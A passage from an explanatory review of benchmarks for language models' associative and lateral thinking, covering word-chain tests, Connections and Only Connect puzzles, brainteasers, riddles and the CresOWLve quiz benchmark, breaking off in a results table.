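A test can also bring back links by asking for a chain of words, each suggested by the one before. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) does this with PACE (Parallel Association Chain Evaluation). The model gives three associations to a seed word, then extends each into a separate chain of 20 words, including the seed, and explains each step. A chain from "rock" can go through "stone", "pebble", "beach", "sand", "hourglass", "time", "clock", "alarm" and "fire". PACE uses 110 seed words from 22 areas of meaning, so a single memorised list helps much less than it does in the Divergent Association Task.

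The score for each word after the seed is its average distance from all the earlier words in the chain. If *D*(*n*, *i*) is the distance between the *n*th and *i*th words, then:

score of word *n* = [*D*(*n*, 1) + *D*(*n*, 2) + … + *D*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

The chain's score is the average of these word scores. For example, suppose the chain is "sand", "hourglass", "time", with invented distances of 0.5 between "sand" and "hourglass", 0.4 between "hourglass" and "time", and 0.9 between "sand" and "time". The second word scores 0.5 and the third scores (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, so the chain scores 0.575. Each step is short, but the large distance between "sand" and "time" raises the score. A chain that kept returning to words about beaches would score lower.

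But the formula doesn't measure whether the steps make sense, so a list of random words would probably score very well, as it does on the Divergent Association Task. Asking for explanations encourages a model to follow the rules, but the explanations don't affect the score.

Qiu and Hu compared 30 models' PACE results with their creative writing rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is strong for such a simple test, but the correlation with Chatbot Arena's overall ranking was 0.66, so much of what PACE measures may be general ability. The correlation with creative writing also depends on the embeddings used, falling from 0.74 with FastText to 0.53 with GloVe.

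Qiu and Hu compared the models with people, using chains that an earlier study had collected from a representative group of American adults and from professional actors. The seeds were six ordinary words, such as "bear", "candle" and "toaster". Four leading models from the spring of 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about the same as the general group, with no statistically significant difference. The actors scored higher than both the models and the general group.

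People also varied far more than the models did. Their chains scored between 0.35 and 0.85, while the models' scored between 0.69 and 0.83. Qiu and Hu reasonably take this as a sign that models are reliable, but they didn't clean the human data, so some of the lowest scores may come from people who misunderstood the task or didn't try very hard.

The actors' lead may come partly from the kinds of links they made. Models and people both relied heavily on words that often go together, such as "dog" and "bark". But people also linked words by sound, and the actors made more links that fitted none of the usual categories, which Qiu and Hu suspect came from personal experience. Someone who once lost a ring at a bakery might go from "ring" to "bread". To anyone else, that link would look like a random jump, and the program would score it the same way, so a high score could reflect many private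 associations or just a lack of connection between the words.

### Uses for a brick, and whether models have improved

The Alternative Uses Task is an older and more widely used test of divergent thinking. It asks people to think of uses for a common object, such as a brick, which could hold a door open or be ground into powder to colour paint. Researchers may score the number of ideas and their variety, detail and originality. Unlike a list of unrelated words, a use has to make at least some sense.

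Because the test is so well known, contamination is a serious problem. According to Qiu and Hu, Claire Stevenson and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3 could give answers copied directly from psychology journals and test manuals, which is direct evidence of factual recall on a test meant to elicit new ideas. A copied use can still score high for originality if few people give it, since the scoring doesn't involve searching the training data.

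Haase and colleagues gave both tests to their 14 models in February and March 2025. For the Alternative Uses Task, they asked for uses for objects including an umbrella, a fork and a toothbrush. An automatic system called OpenScoring rated the originality of the answers, and they compared the models' scores with those of 151 people. Every model scored above the average person, with averages between the 66th and 78th percentiles, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of human scores.

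The same models scored quite differently on the two tests. On the Divergent Association Task, average scores ranged from the 23rd percentile for a small DeepSeek model to above the 80th for Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok beta. Haase and colleagues suggest that scores on the Alternative Uses Task may be higher and more even because the test is common in training data. That is plausible, given what GPT-3 did, but they didn't check for copied answers. The word task may also be harder for some models to follow.

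Individual models were inconsistent too. Across 100 attempts per model at the word task, scores for single lists ranged from below the 1st percentile of human scores to above the 99th. Even GPT-4.5, which averaged around the 75th percentile, scored below the human median six times. A study that used one list per model could have ranked the models in almost any order.

Haase and colleagues found no evidence that models had become more creative since 2023. On the word task, GPT-4o averaged 77.3 in 2025, well below the 84.6 that Hubert and colleagues had reported for GPT-4 in 2023. These are different models, and test conditions may explain much of the gap, since Schapiro and colleagues later got an average of 84.5 from GPT-4o with a different prompt and higher temperatures.

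On the Alternative Uses Task, the average originality rating across five objects rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3.67 in the 2025 data. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but a test with only five objects can't rule out a real improvement, and the estimated effect was large, at 1.4 standard deviations.

The best models have become better at naming unrelated words since Haase and colleagues ran their tests. In Schapiro and colleagues' tests, which used the same method throughout, scores for OpenAI's main models rose from 78.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 84.5 for GPT-4o, 89.7 for GPT-5 and 91.7 for GPT-5.4. The rise isn't uniform, since the reasoning model o3-mini scored only 76.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 88.5.

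## Connections and Only Connect: grouping words among misleading clues

In the Remote Associates Test, the three clues are already grouped. In *Only Connect*, a British television quiz, and Connections, a daily game from the New York Times, the solver must sort sixteen jumbled words into four groups of four and work out what links the words in each group. The setters also include red herrings, words that seem to fit in a group where they don't belong.

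Doyle (2024), in *LLMs as Method Actors*, gives a Connections puzzle from August 2024 as an example. In alphabetical order, its words are:

BABE, BOO-BOO, BUZZ, DAISY, DANCE, FLUB, GAFFE, GOOF, JASMINE, LOU, MICKEY, PETUNIA, POLLINATE, POPPY, STING, YOGI

Mickey, Daisy, Yogi and Boo-Boo are all cartoon characters, and a group needs exactly four words. But the other twelve words can't be sorted into three groups of four. "Gaffe", "flub" and "goof" all mean a mistake, and "petunia", "jasmine" and "poppy" are all flowers, but neither group has a fourth word among those left. "Boo-boo" and "daisy" complete these two groups, so the cartoon group must be wrong. "Buzz", "dance", "pollinate" and "sting" are all things bees do. The remaining words, Lou, Babe, Yogi and Mickey, are the first names of famous New York Yankees players. Someone who knows nothing about baseball can still get this group,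 because no other words are left.

A red herring can also suggest a group that is incomplete. *NYT-CONNECTIONS* (Loredo Lopez, McDonald and Emami, 2024) includes a puzzle where "normal", "standard" and "benchmark" look like three of the four words in a group, but "normal" belongs with "dry", "oily" and "combination" as a type of skin. *Connecting the Dots* (Samadarshi, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) shows a game where "likes", "followers" and "shares" suggest social media, but "likes" goes with "apartment", "insults" and "shovels", because "digs" can mean any of them. Finding that link requires something close to an associative leap, since an apartment and an insult seem unrelated until the solver thinks of "digs", which isn't in the grid.

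### Fixation and the Einstellung effect

A solver who spots the cartoon characters first may find it hard to see "boo-boo" as a word for a mistake. Psychologists use the term fixation when an early wrong idea blocks the right one. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments that cause fixation by showing people wrong words before they attempt Remote Associates items. One hypothesis is that anything that makes the wrong words easier to remember, such as repetition, makes the items harder to solve.

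In the closely related Einstellung effect, experience with earlier problems creates the obstacle. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water jugs. To measure 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3, a person can fill the largest, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that could be solved the same way, Luchins asked people to measure 20 units with jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The familiar method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, and many people used it without noticing that 23 − 3 also makes 20.

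A language model may fixate because of how it generates text. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model predicts each piece of text from what it has already written, so its first ideas influence the rest. Once a model has written "cartoon characters: Mickey, Daisy", "Yogi" becomes a likely next word. If the model must write its final answer immediately, it also can't first check whether the flower group is one word short.

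### The Only Connect study

Alavi Naeini and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 494 puzzles, called walls, from the quiz. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 up to ten solved walls as examples, then asked them to write out the four groups directly. GPT-4 solved 7 walls at best (1.4%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 2. The teams on the show had solved 285 (58%).

The comparison favours the human contestants, who play in teams of three and learn immediately whether each guess is right. The models had one attempt and a limit of 144 tokens (words or word fragments), which left little room to work through the puzzle. Many of the links, such as "Female Radio 1 DJs", also depend on British culture. Still, GPT-4 got only 14% of the individual groups right, compared with 71% for the teams.

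To find out how much the red herrings mattered, Alavi Naeini and colleagues made two easier sets of walls. In one, they swapped groups at random between walls, which kept the original links but broke up most of the deliberate overlaps. GPT-4's best result rose from 7 solved walls to 68. For the other, they used WordNet to build walls without red herrings, using synonyms and members of ordinary categories. GPT-4 solved up to 471 of these (95%).

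The second result is weak evidence about red herrings because the WordNet walls also had much easier links. The random swap is a better test. It made GPT-4 almost ten times as successful, so the overlaps clearly matter. But GPT-4 still failed on 86% of the swapped walls, so it couldn't find many of the links even with most of the deliberate red herrings removed.

*Think Globally, Group Locally* (Guerra-Solano, Li and Li, 2025) used a similar test with groups from 511 Connections games. Guesses could earn partial credit, so a group with three of its four words right scored 0.75. GPT-4 averaged 0.707 on puzzles from the original games and 0.813 on puzzles that mixed groups from different games. It averaged 0.943 on simpler English groups written by the study's annotators. Red herrings and difficult links again both lowered the score.

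The survey *Creativity in AI (2024)* treats the Only Connect result as a form of fixation, but overlapping groups make a puzzle harder for any solver because more wrong answers look right. Neither study gave its reshuffled puzzles to people, so we can't tell whether red herrings hurt models more than they hurt people.

In *Missed Connections*, Todd, Merino and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. They let models guess one group at a time and told them whether each guess was right. GPT-4 Turbo solved 51% of puzzles when its first guess was correct, 14% when three of the four words in that guess belonged together, and 2% when the guess was further off. Some of this pattern must come from puzzle difficulty, since a hard puzzle makes both the first guess and later ones more likely to fail. But the models also fell into "rabbit holes", where they used up all their guesses on a single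 group that was nearly right, which looks much more like fixation.

### One game, several ways to score it

GPT-4 Turbo solved nearly all the Remote Associates items in the tests by Schapiro and colleagues, but only 29.2% of Todd and colleagues' 250 Connections puzzles. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 38.9%. The puzzles can't have been in the model's training data, which ended in April 2023, because the game began that June.

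Results from different studies of Connections are hard to compare, because researchers count different things as success:

| Study | Puzzles | Rule | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | 250 | Whole puzzle, with up to 5 wrong guesses | GPT-4 Turbo, 38.9% | Not tested |
| Doyle | 100 | Whole puzzle, with up to 3 wrong guesses | o1-preview, 100% | Not tested |
| Samadarshi and colleagues | 438 | Whole puzzle in one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18% | Experts, over 60% (on 50 of the puzzles) |
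| Loredo Lopez and colleagues | 100 | Whole puzzle in one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 11% | 39% |
| Loredo Lopez and colleagues | 100 | Share of groups found, with retries but no hints | GPT-4o, 45% | 56% |

The rules for attempts and scoring can affect results more than the choice of model. GPT-4o found 45% of the groups when Loredo Lopez and colleagues allowed retries, but solved only 8% of whole puzzles in one attempt. It also solved 8% in an earlier version of Samadarshi and colleagues' study, which used 200 games.

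The human figures come from very few people. Loredo Lopez and colleagues tested three people, and Samadarshi and colleagues recruited five experts and twelve novices from their acquaintances. The novices found an average of 1.37 groups per game, slightly fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.52 on the same games. In late 2024, the best ordinary language models played about as well as novices.

The order in which a prompt lists the words can greatly change a model's score. An early investigation reported that GPT-3.5 solved 65% of the first 60 puzzles, but when Todd and colleagues repeated it with the words in random order, the model solved 3.3%. They then found that the original prompts had listed the words group by group, so the model only needed to split the list into consecutive fours. When they used that order, the model again solved exactly 65%.

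### The hardest links

Three linguists sorted all 1,752 groups in Samadarshi and colleagues' games by the knowledge they require. Here are the types, from the one the models handled best to the one they handled worst:

| Knowledge | Example | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Related meanings | Conformists: followers, lemmings, puppets, sheep | 1,045 |
| Facts about the world | Newspapers: globe, mirror, post, sun | 266 |
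| Loose association | Red things, including Mars and strawberry | 137 |
| Sound, spelling or word parts | Silent "w": answer, two, wrist, wrong | 44 |
| Set phrases | "Fire" comes first: ant, drill, island, opal | 168 |
| Form and meaning together | Ends of social media names: book, gram, in, tube | 92 |

In every category, the models got fewer than half the groups right. To count as right, an answer needed the correct four words and a correct explanation. This excluded only a few lucky groupings. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a group, it usually named the link correctly too.

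The set phrases, such as the "fire" example from Todd and colleagues, use the same kind of link as Bowden and Jung-Beeman's Remote Associates items. Someone who sees only "ant", "drill" and "opal" can look for a word that goes with all three. In a grid, nothing suggests grouping them, and "ant" may seem to belong with other insects. Models that did well on the Remote Associates Test could find the link once they had the right words, but were much worse at picking those words out of sixteen.

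### What changes when a model can reason first

In August 2024 the New York Times reported that even artificial intelligence could not reliably solve Connections. The following month OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It solved 79% of Doyle's 100 puzzles when it had to give the whole solution at once, and all of them when it could guess one group at a time, with each guess marked right or wrong.

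Doyle also got much better results from GPT-4o without any retraining. The model solved 27% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 41% when asked to think step by step, and 86% with a series of separate prompts that divided the work into stages. Doyle had revised this last method after a first version reached 78%, so some of the gain may be specific to these puzzles. But the improvement is too large for that to explain most of it. GPT-4o evidently had much of the knowledge it needed, and failed with the plain prompt because it didn't use that knowledge well.

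The contrast is even larger within newer models. For *FlagEval Findings Report (2025)*, a team from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University ran each model four times on 31 Connections puzzles. GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 8.1% |
| Low | 88.7% |
| Medium | 93.5% |
| High | 94.4% |

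Almost all of the gain comes from the first step up. Lech Mazur, who runs a public leaderboard for a harder version of the game with added trick words, found a similar gap between GPT-5.2's score without reasoning (27.5) and with the most reasoning (89.3). His scores aren't directly comparable with the FlagEval team's, because he changes the puzzles and gives partial credit.

These results suggest that models solve the puzzles mainly by searching and checking, since their immediate answers are usually wrong. A model that can write out intermediate steps can list the cartoon characters, find that the flower group is one word short, and start again.

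But checking only rejects bad ideas, and a model still has to generate good ones. Counting the remaining words can reveal that "likes" doesn't belong with social media, but it won't produce "digs". The scores don't show whether a model found "digs" by listing every meaning of every word or produced it among its first few ideas, which would be closer to a leap.

The written reasoning may not settle this either, because it doesn't always match the model's answer. The FlagEval team describe a case from another kind of word puzzle in which the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning ended with a wrong solution, but the model then gave the right answer, which the summary had never mentioned. Model labels can also be misleading. One version of Qwen3 without a separate reasoning stage solved 70.2% of the Connections puzzles, while its reasoning counterpart solved 50.8%. On the other word puzzles,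 the team noticed that many models without such a stage, or with it switched off, wrote out very long lists of possibilities anyway.

A poor immediate answer doesn't set models apart from people either. Few people could name all four groups at first glance, and Connections has no time limit. A fairer comparison would test models and people under the same time limits, first a few seconds and then a few minutes.

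### New puzzles and average players

The FlagEval team chose puzzles from May 2025 onwards to test whether contamination explained models' high scores on older ones. Most of their models had finished training by then, and the best still came close to a perfect score, so memorised solutions can't be the main reason for their success. The models may still have recalled individual links, though, because a new puzzle can reuse an old group, and phrases like "fire ant" and "fire drill" have long been common.

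Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of the 31 puzzles (96.8%) in a single run. Some of the puzzles had been on the web for months when Google released the model in November 2025, so contamination is harder to rule out. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 96.8 on Mazur's harder version. In June 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 92.7 on a Connections ranking of older models, just ahead of the previous leader's 92.5.

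Mazur also compared models with the newspaper's players under rules like those of the real game. The average player solved about 71% of puzzles, and o1 solved 98.9% in simulated play. The human sample is much larger than those in the academic studies, although it includes only people who choose to play. On this evidence, reasoning models passed the average player by the end of 2024, only months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 18% of games in one attempt.

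### Fixation outside the grid

In Connections, every word must end up in a group of four, so a tempting wrong group usually leaves another group short. This gives solvers an unusually good way to detect red herrings. Most problems have no such check, and newer models still get some of them wrong.

*The Riddle Riddle (2026)* tested models on riddles that depend on a trick and riddles that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98.8% of the riddles with a trick but only 30.1% of those without one, often because it invented a clever solution to a plain question. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.5% to 46.6%. This resembles the Einstellung effect, with training on many riddles in place of Luchins's practice problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%, so not all current models have this weakness.

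*Wrong and More Confident (2026)* reports that adding a red herring to graduate economics exam questions sharply reduced models' accuracy. The models still gave an explanation about as often (92.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% before), and their answers followed from their stated reasoning nearly as often. The red herring had misdirected the reasoning itself, so a reader who checked only whether the argument was consistent would usually have missed the mistake.

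## Brainteasers: insight or brute force?

A solver can get a brainteaser right through one good idea or by checking every possibility, and counting correct answers doesn't distinguish between the two. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to tell them apart in *Creativity or Brute Force?*. They took the 250 hardest maths puzzles and the 250 hardest logic puzzles from Braingle, a website where people post brainteasers with solutions and vote on their difficulty. Students from a college maths club then removed the badly worded ones, leaving 242 maths puzzles and 236 logic puzzles.

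### One puzzle solved both ways

In one of the maths puzzles, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue that sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

Both solutions start the same way. If Sandy has *S*, Sue has *U* and the sum is *x*, then *S* + *x* = *U* − *x* and *U* + *x* = 2(*S* − *x*). Eliminating *x* gives 5*U* = 7*S*, so *S* = 5*k* and *U* = 7*k* for some whole number *k*.

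A brute-force solver tries every *k*. With *k* = 2, Sue has 14 and Sandy has 10, but moving the 1 to the end gives 41, not 10. The search fails 76,922 times before *k* = 76,923 gives Sue $538,461 and Sandy $384,615. It must then continue to *k* = 142,857 to rule out a second answer.

The short solution turns "move the first digit to the end" into arithmetic. If *d* is Sue's first digit and *R* is the number formed by the other *m* digits, then *U* = *d* × 10^*m* + *R* and *S* = 10*R* + *d*. Substituting these into 5*U* = 7*S* gives:

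65*R* = *d* × (5 × 10^*m* − 7)

The left side is a multiple of 5 and the bracket never is, so *d* must be 5. That leaves 13*R* = 5 × 10^*m* − 7. For amounts of two to six digits, the right side is 43, 493, 4,993, 49,993 or 499,993, and only the last is divisible by 13. So *R* is 38,461 and Sue has $538,461, which the insight lets us find with five checks instead of 142,857.

With no special instructions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 worked out the ratio and then wrote that "a direct check" gave the answer. When Han and colleagues told it to avoid brute force, it used digit arithmetic. That may not be much of a leap, since many people who enter maths competitions know the trick. A solution using repeating decimals would draw on a more remote link. 7/13 is 0.538461538461… and 5/13 is 0.384615384615…, so the answer also appears in these two decimals. The study's labels would put the digit arithmetic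 and the repeating-decimal solution in the same class.

### What the labels show

Han and colleagues define brute force as a simple, exhaustive search through the possibilities. Typical signs are computer code, guessing and checking, and calculations that a person couldn't feasibly do. A creative solution uses a pattern or a new view of the problem to avoid most of that work. They had o3 mark every answer as right or wrong and label every solution as brute force or not. These are the results when the prompt simply asked for step-by-step reasoning:

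| Solver | Maths: correct | Maths: brute force | Logic: correct | Logic: brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 17.2% | 36.4% | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 41.2% | 37.6% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 42.4% | 33.6% | 24.4% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.0% | 40.8% | 37.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 24.1% | 49.2% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8% | 20.0% | 44.6% | 16.5% |
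| OpenAI o3 | 79.6% | 13.0% | 68.4% | 17.9% |
| Braingle's human solutions | – | 13.2% | – | 10.0% |

Han and colleagues conclude that models use brute force less as they become more capable. That fits the three strongest models but not the others, since DeepSeek V3 used brute force most often and still solved more puzzles than the three models above it in the table. The labels also cover wrong solutions, so a weak model can have a low brute-force rate because it fails in some other way.

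A second prompt warned that unnecessary brute force would earn no credit. On the maths puzzles, o3's brute-force rate fell from 13.0% to 6.3%, while its accuracy stayed at 79.6%. o3 may already have been able to find the better solutions and only needed to be asked, or it may have searched as before and written up the result more neatly.

Hints had a similar effect on the logic puzzles, cutting o3's brute-force rate from 17.9% to 9.4% but raising its accuracy only from 68.4% to 70.0%. A hint can supply part of the insight, so the lower brute-force rate doesn't show that o3 could have found the insight alone.

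Han and colleagues also rewrote 30 of the hardest maths puzzles as plain competition problems, without the story. The three models they tested did slightly better, but most results stayed the same, so understanding the story wasn't the main difficulty.

The labels may not be reliable. Han and colleagues checked a sample of o3's correctness judgments by hand, but they don't describe a similar check of its brute-force labels. In a related analysis, o3 and DeepSeek R1 each divided the same 28 human solutions into steps and labelled each step creative or rudimentary. Both counted an average of 7.8 steps per solution, but o3 labelled 2.1 of them creative and R1 labelled 3.9. One puzzle asks for a number that isn't a palindrome but whose cube is. DeepSeek V3 gave up an orderly search and guessed 26, and o3 labelled that step creative even though the guess was wrong, since the cube of 26 is 17,576.

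### Can written working reveal an insight?

DeepSeek R1 gave a final answer with no working so often that Han and colleagues excluded its solutions when they counted steps. This may partly explain R1's low brute-force rate, because a judge can't label a search that the model didn't write down.

Models can also invent reasons to reject a correct solution. One puzzle asks for a way to make 5 from two 2s, and the official answer is the square root of .2 to the power −2. When Han and colleagues presented this answer to DeepSeek V3 as its own mistake, the model objected that ".2" contains an implied zero. All the models they tested this way usually agreed that a correct solution was wrong.

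A sudden change of direction in a model's working is weak evidence of insight too. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million worked answers to crossword clues, maths problems and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed strategy partway through about 6% of them, and those answers were generally less accurate. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. *AhaPro* (2026) looked for "aha" moments in models' working on rebuses, puzzles that represent words with pictures and symbols. Only 21.1% of the apparent "aha" moments in English, and 47.5% in Chinese, involved a substantial rethinking of the puzzle.

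Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they solved matchstick puzzles. It points out that nobody can observe insight directly. Solving a problem designed to require insight doesn't prove that the solver had an insight.

People also use trial and error. According to *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study of Japanese riddles, solvers typically explore this way and often end with a sudden "aha". Few people post their failed attempts on Braingle, so the table probably understates how much trial and error its human solvers used.

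Many good solutions combine an idea with a search. In one Braingle puzzle, the solver must arrange the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9 and 9 so that the whole number and every pair of neighbouring digits are prime both forwards and backwards. The published solution uses the fact that a 9 can stand only next to a 7 to help cut 2,520 arrangements to a handful, then tests those. Estimating how much of the search each idea removed would be more informative than labelling such a solution "brute force" or "not brute force".

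### Testing for remembered answers

Braingle's puzzles and solutions are public, so a model may also solve a puzzle by remembering the answer, without insight or search. Han and colleagues take the models' many mistakes as a sign that contamination is limited, but the models could still have memorised some of the puzzles they got right.

*BRAINTEASER* (Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test of lateral thinking puzzles, included a control for memorization. These puzzles look impossible until the solver drops the obvious reading of a word or situation. For example, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays two days and rides out on Wednesday. The solution is that Wednesday is his horse's name.

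Each of the 373 original puzzles has two variants. The first rewords the question and keeps the answer. The second moves the trick to a new setting, so the cowboy becomes a pilot who leaves Los Angeles on Tuesday, flies for 48 hours and lands in Tokyo on Tuesday, in a plane named Tuesday. A model that has only memorized the answer about the horse should fail this second variant.

On puzzles like the cowboy's, with four answers to choose from, ChatGPT got 60.8% of the originals right, 59.3% of the reworded versions and 67.9% of those moved to a new setting. Memorisation should have made the moved puzzles harder. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these puzzles had weaker misleading associations, which would make them easier and less useful as a control for memorisation. ChatGPT solved all three versions of only 39.7% of the puzzles, compared with 88.9% for three human experts tested on a sample.

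On the same test, GPT-4 showed the expected pattern in *Weak-eval-Strong* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), solving 93.5% of the original puzzles, 89.9% of the reworded ones and 83.4% of those moved to a new setting. Most systems in a 2024 research contest that used these puzzles were also inconsistent across versions, and *SemEval-2024 Task 9* (2024) reports that moving a puzzle caused more trouble than rewording it. So memory probably helped, but GPT-4 could still apply most of the tricks in a new setting, at least when choosing from four answers.

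The plain questions that misled models in *The Riddle Riddle* were real riddles with the trick removed. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday. People answered 80.5% of these altered riddles correctly, while nine models averaged 50.7%. On the real riddles, people scored 50.5% and the models averaged 84.9%.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model could reproduce a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, which is good evidence that memorization contributed to both results. The comparison with people is less fair, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. They also ran every model without extended reasoning, even though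 extended reasoning had made a large difference on Connections.

### Asking questions about a strange story

Situation puzzles make more of the solving process visible. One player knows the full story behind a strange event, and the other tries to work it out with yes-or-no questions. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a hunter fires his gun, realises his mistake seconds later and is dead within minutes. A solver might ask whether he shot himself or whether someone fired back. In fact, the shot set off an avalanche.

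Chen and colleagues collected 975 of these puzzles. WizardLM-2, a language model that had the answers, replied "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" to the model being tested. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 71.0% of the easy puzzles, 36.9% of the medium ones and 17.3% of the hard ones. *LatEval* (2023) uses a similar game with puzzles in English and Chinese.

This format gives no list of answers to choose from, and the questions show which assumptions a solver is testing. But the scores record only whether the solver succeeded and how many rounds it took, so a lucky guess can score the same as a well-planned series of questions. WizardLM-2 would also mark a different story wrong, even though it may fit all the replies.

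### Current models on newer puzzles

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 255 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people set riddles, ciphers and other puzzles for each other. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. On the riddles alone, they solved 84.3% and 67.4% respectively.

GPT-6.1 Sol solved 66.7% of the puzzles posted after its training data ended, compared with 76.7% of those from 2020 or earlier. That gap could be chance, since there were only 56 new puzzles, but two-thirds is a high score on puzzles the model couldn't have memorised.

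Some of its successes look much like convergent thinking. One riddle describes a word whose beginning is a limit, whose end is unlit and whose middle shows that something is done, although what the word describes is never done. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "infinite", which contains "inf" (a mathematical term for a lower limit), "nite" and "fini". Claude Opus 5.5 answered "unlimited", which fits the general meaning but not the clues about the word's parts.

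Both models still relied on hints to solve some puzzles. About 40 of the 255 puzzles came with hints from their setters, and removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score on those puzzles from 55.3% to 44.7% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50.0% to 35.0%.

There were 17 puzzles that none of the nine models in the study solved. Several of these hide a message in the way the puzzle is presented. Another is a short riddle about something that is gone before you know it, yet goes on and on. The setter's answer is "pi/pie", but both leading models answered "time". The judge marked this wrong, although it fits the clues about as well.

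## CresOWLve: quiz questions that separate recall from association

*CRESOWLVE* (Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues, 2026) turns questions from *What? Where? When?*, a Russian television quiz that began in 1975, into a benchmark in Russian and English. On the show, a team of six experts has one minute to discuss a viewer's question and agree on an answer. Tens of thousands of teams also play a club version. The questions usually require both a good deal of knowledge and a way of connecting it, whereas a solver needs almost no knowledge of the world to work out that a cowboy's horse is called Wednesday. The researchers wanted to know whether models that get the quiz questions wrong lack the facts or fail to connect them.

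One question describes a hero in a wartime novel who looks up at the trails of aeroplanes and the bursts of anti-aircraft shells. Together these form an unpleasant "picture", but the setter has put that word in place of another, which the solver must find. The answer is "melody". A solver could reach it like this:

| Step | Type |
|---|---|
| Aeroplanes leave long, thin trails, which can run side by side | Recalled fact |
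| Anti-aircraft shells burst into small puffs | Recalled fact |
| The sky looks like a sheet of music, with trails for lines and puffs for notes | Associative link |
| Notes on a sheet of music make up a melody | Recalled fact |
| A melody can be unpleasant, so the word fits the sentence | Check |

None of these facts is obscure. The question is hard because it never mentions music, so the solver has to think of written music from the look of the sky alone. The official answer key also accepts "music", "score" and "cacophony".

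### Sorting the questions

A wrong answer to a question like this could have several causes, as an earlier study of the same game found. *LlaMa meets Cheburashka* (Lifar, Protsenko and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta. The model reasoned well in Russian but didn't know many facts specific to Russian-speaking culture, which lowered its score considerably. Other ways of organising its reasoning, some using several agents, raised overall accuracy by 6%. They helped with questions of medium difficulty, where the model knew the necessary facts but couldn't answer straight away.

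Ismayilzada and colleagues tried to remove the cultural problem before testing any models. They collected 3,789 questions from a public database of the game, spread over five difficulty levels assigned by its organisers. GPT-4o picked out 295 questions that depend on a picture, a handout or some other material, and 799 that depend heavily on Russian language or culture. It then translated the other 2,695 into English. Three of the researchers read all of these and removed another 282. One rejected question asked indirectly for the current First Lady of the United States, and its listed answer, Michelle Obama, was out of date.

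GPT-4o also divided the remaining 2,413 questions into two groups. Its instructions defined a question as factual if a solver could answer it by retrieving facts or using simple common sense, and as creative if the solver also had to make a non-obvious connection, notice a hidden twist, reinterpret a word or combine clues indirectly. This gave 2,061 creative questions, which form the benchmark, and 352 factual ones for comparison.

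Much of the study's argument depends on this division, which is not always clear. One question in the factual group involves naming the substance of which a single crystal put 45,000 Swiss people out of work in the 1970s. The answer is quartz, because quartz watches replaced mechanical ones. Someone who has read about this can recall the answer, but anyone else has to connect Swiss jobs to watchmaking, and then watches and crystals to quartz, which is convergent thinking even if each step is fairly obvious.

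Two of the researchers relabelled 50 questions to check GPT-4o's labels. Agreement among the two researchers and GPT-4o was 77%. About half the labels would have matched by chance, and correcting for this gives an agreement score of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were over borderline questions.

Random mistakes in the labels would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is. For example, if 20% of the questions in the factual group actually need a leap and 10% of those in the creative group don't, a true gap of 10 percentage points in accuracy would appear as only 7, assuming the misplaced questions are typical of their kind. But the mistakes may not be random, because GPT-4o saw the answer and the setter's explanation when it chose a label. It may have called a question creative because the explanation was convoluted. Badly written questions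 could then end up in the creative group and lower the models' scores there.

### Scores in English and Russian

The models answered in their own words. GPT-4o judged each answer, using the official answer, any accepted alternatives and the setter's explanation. These are some of the results on the creative questions:

| Model | Reasoning | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
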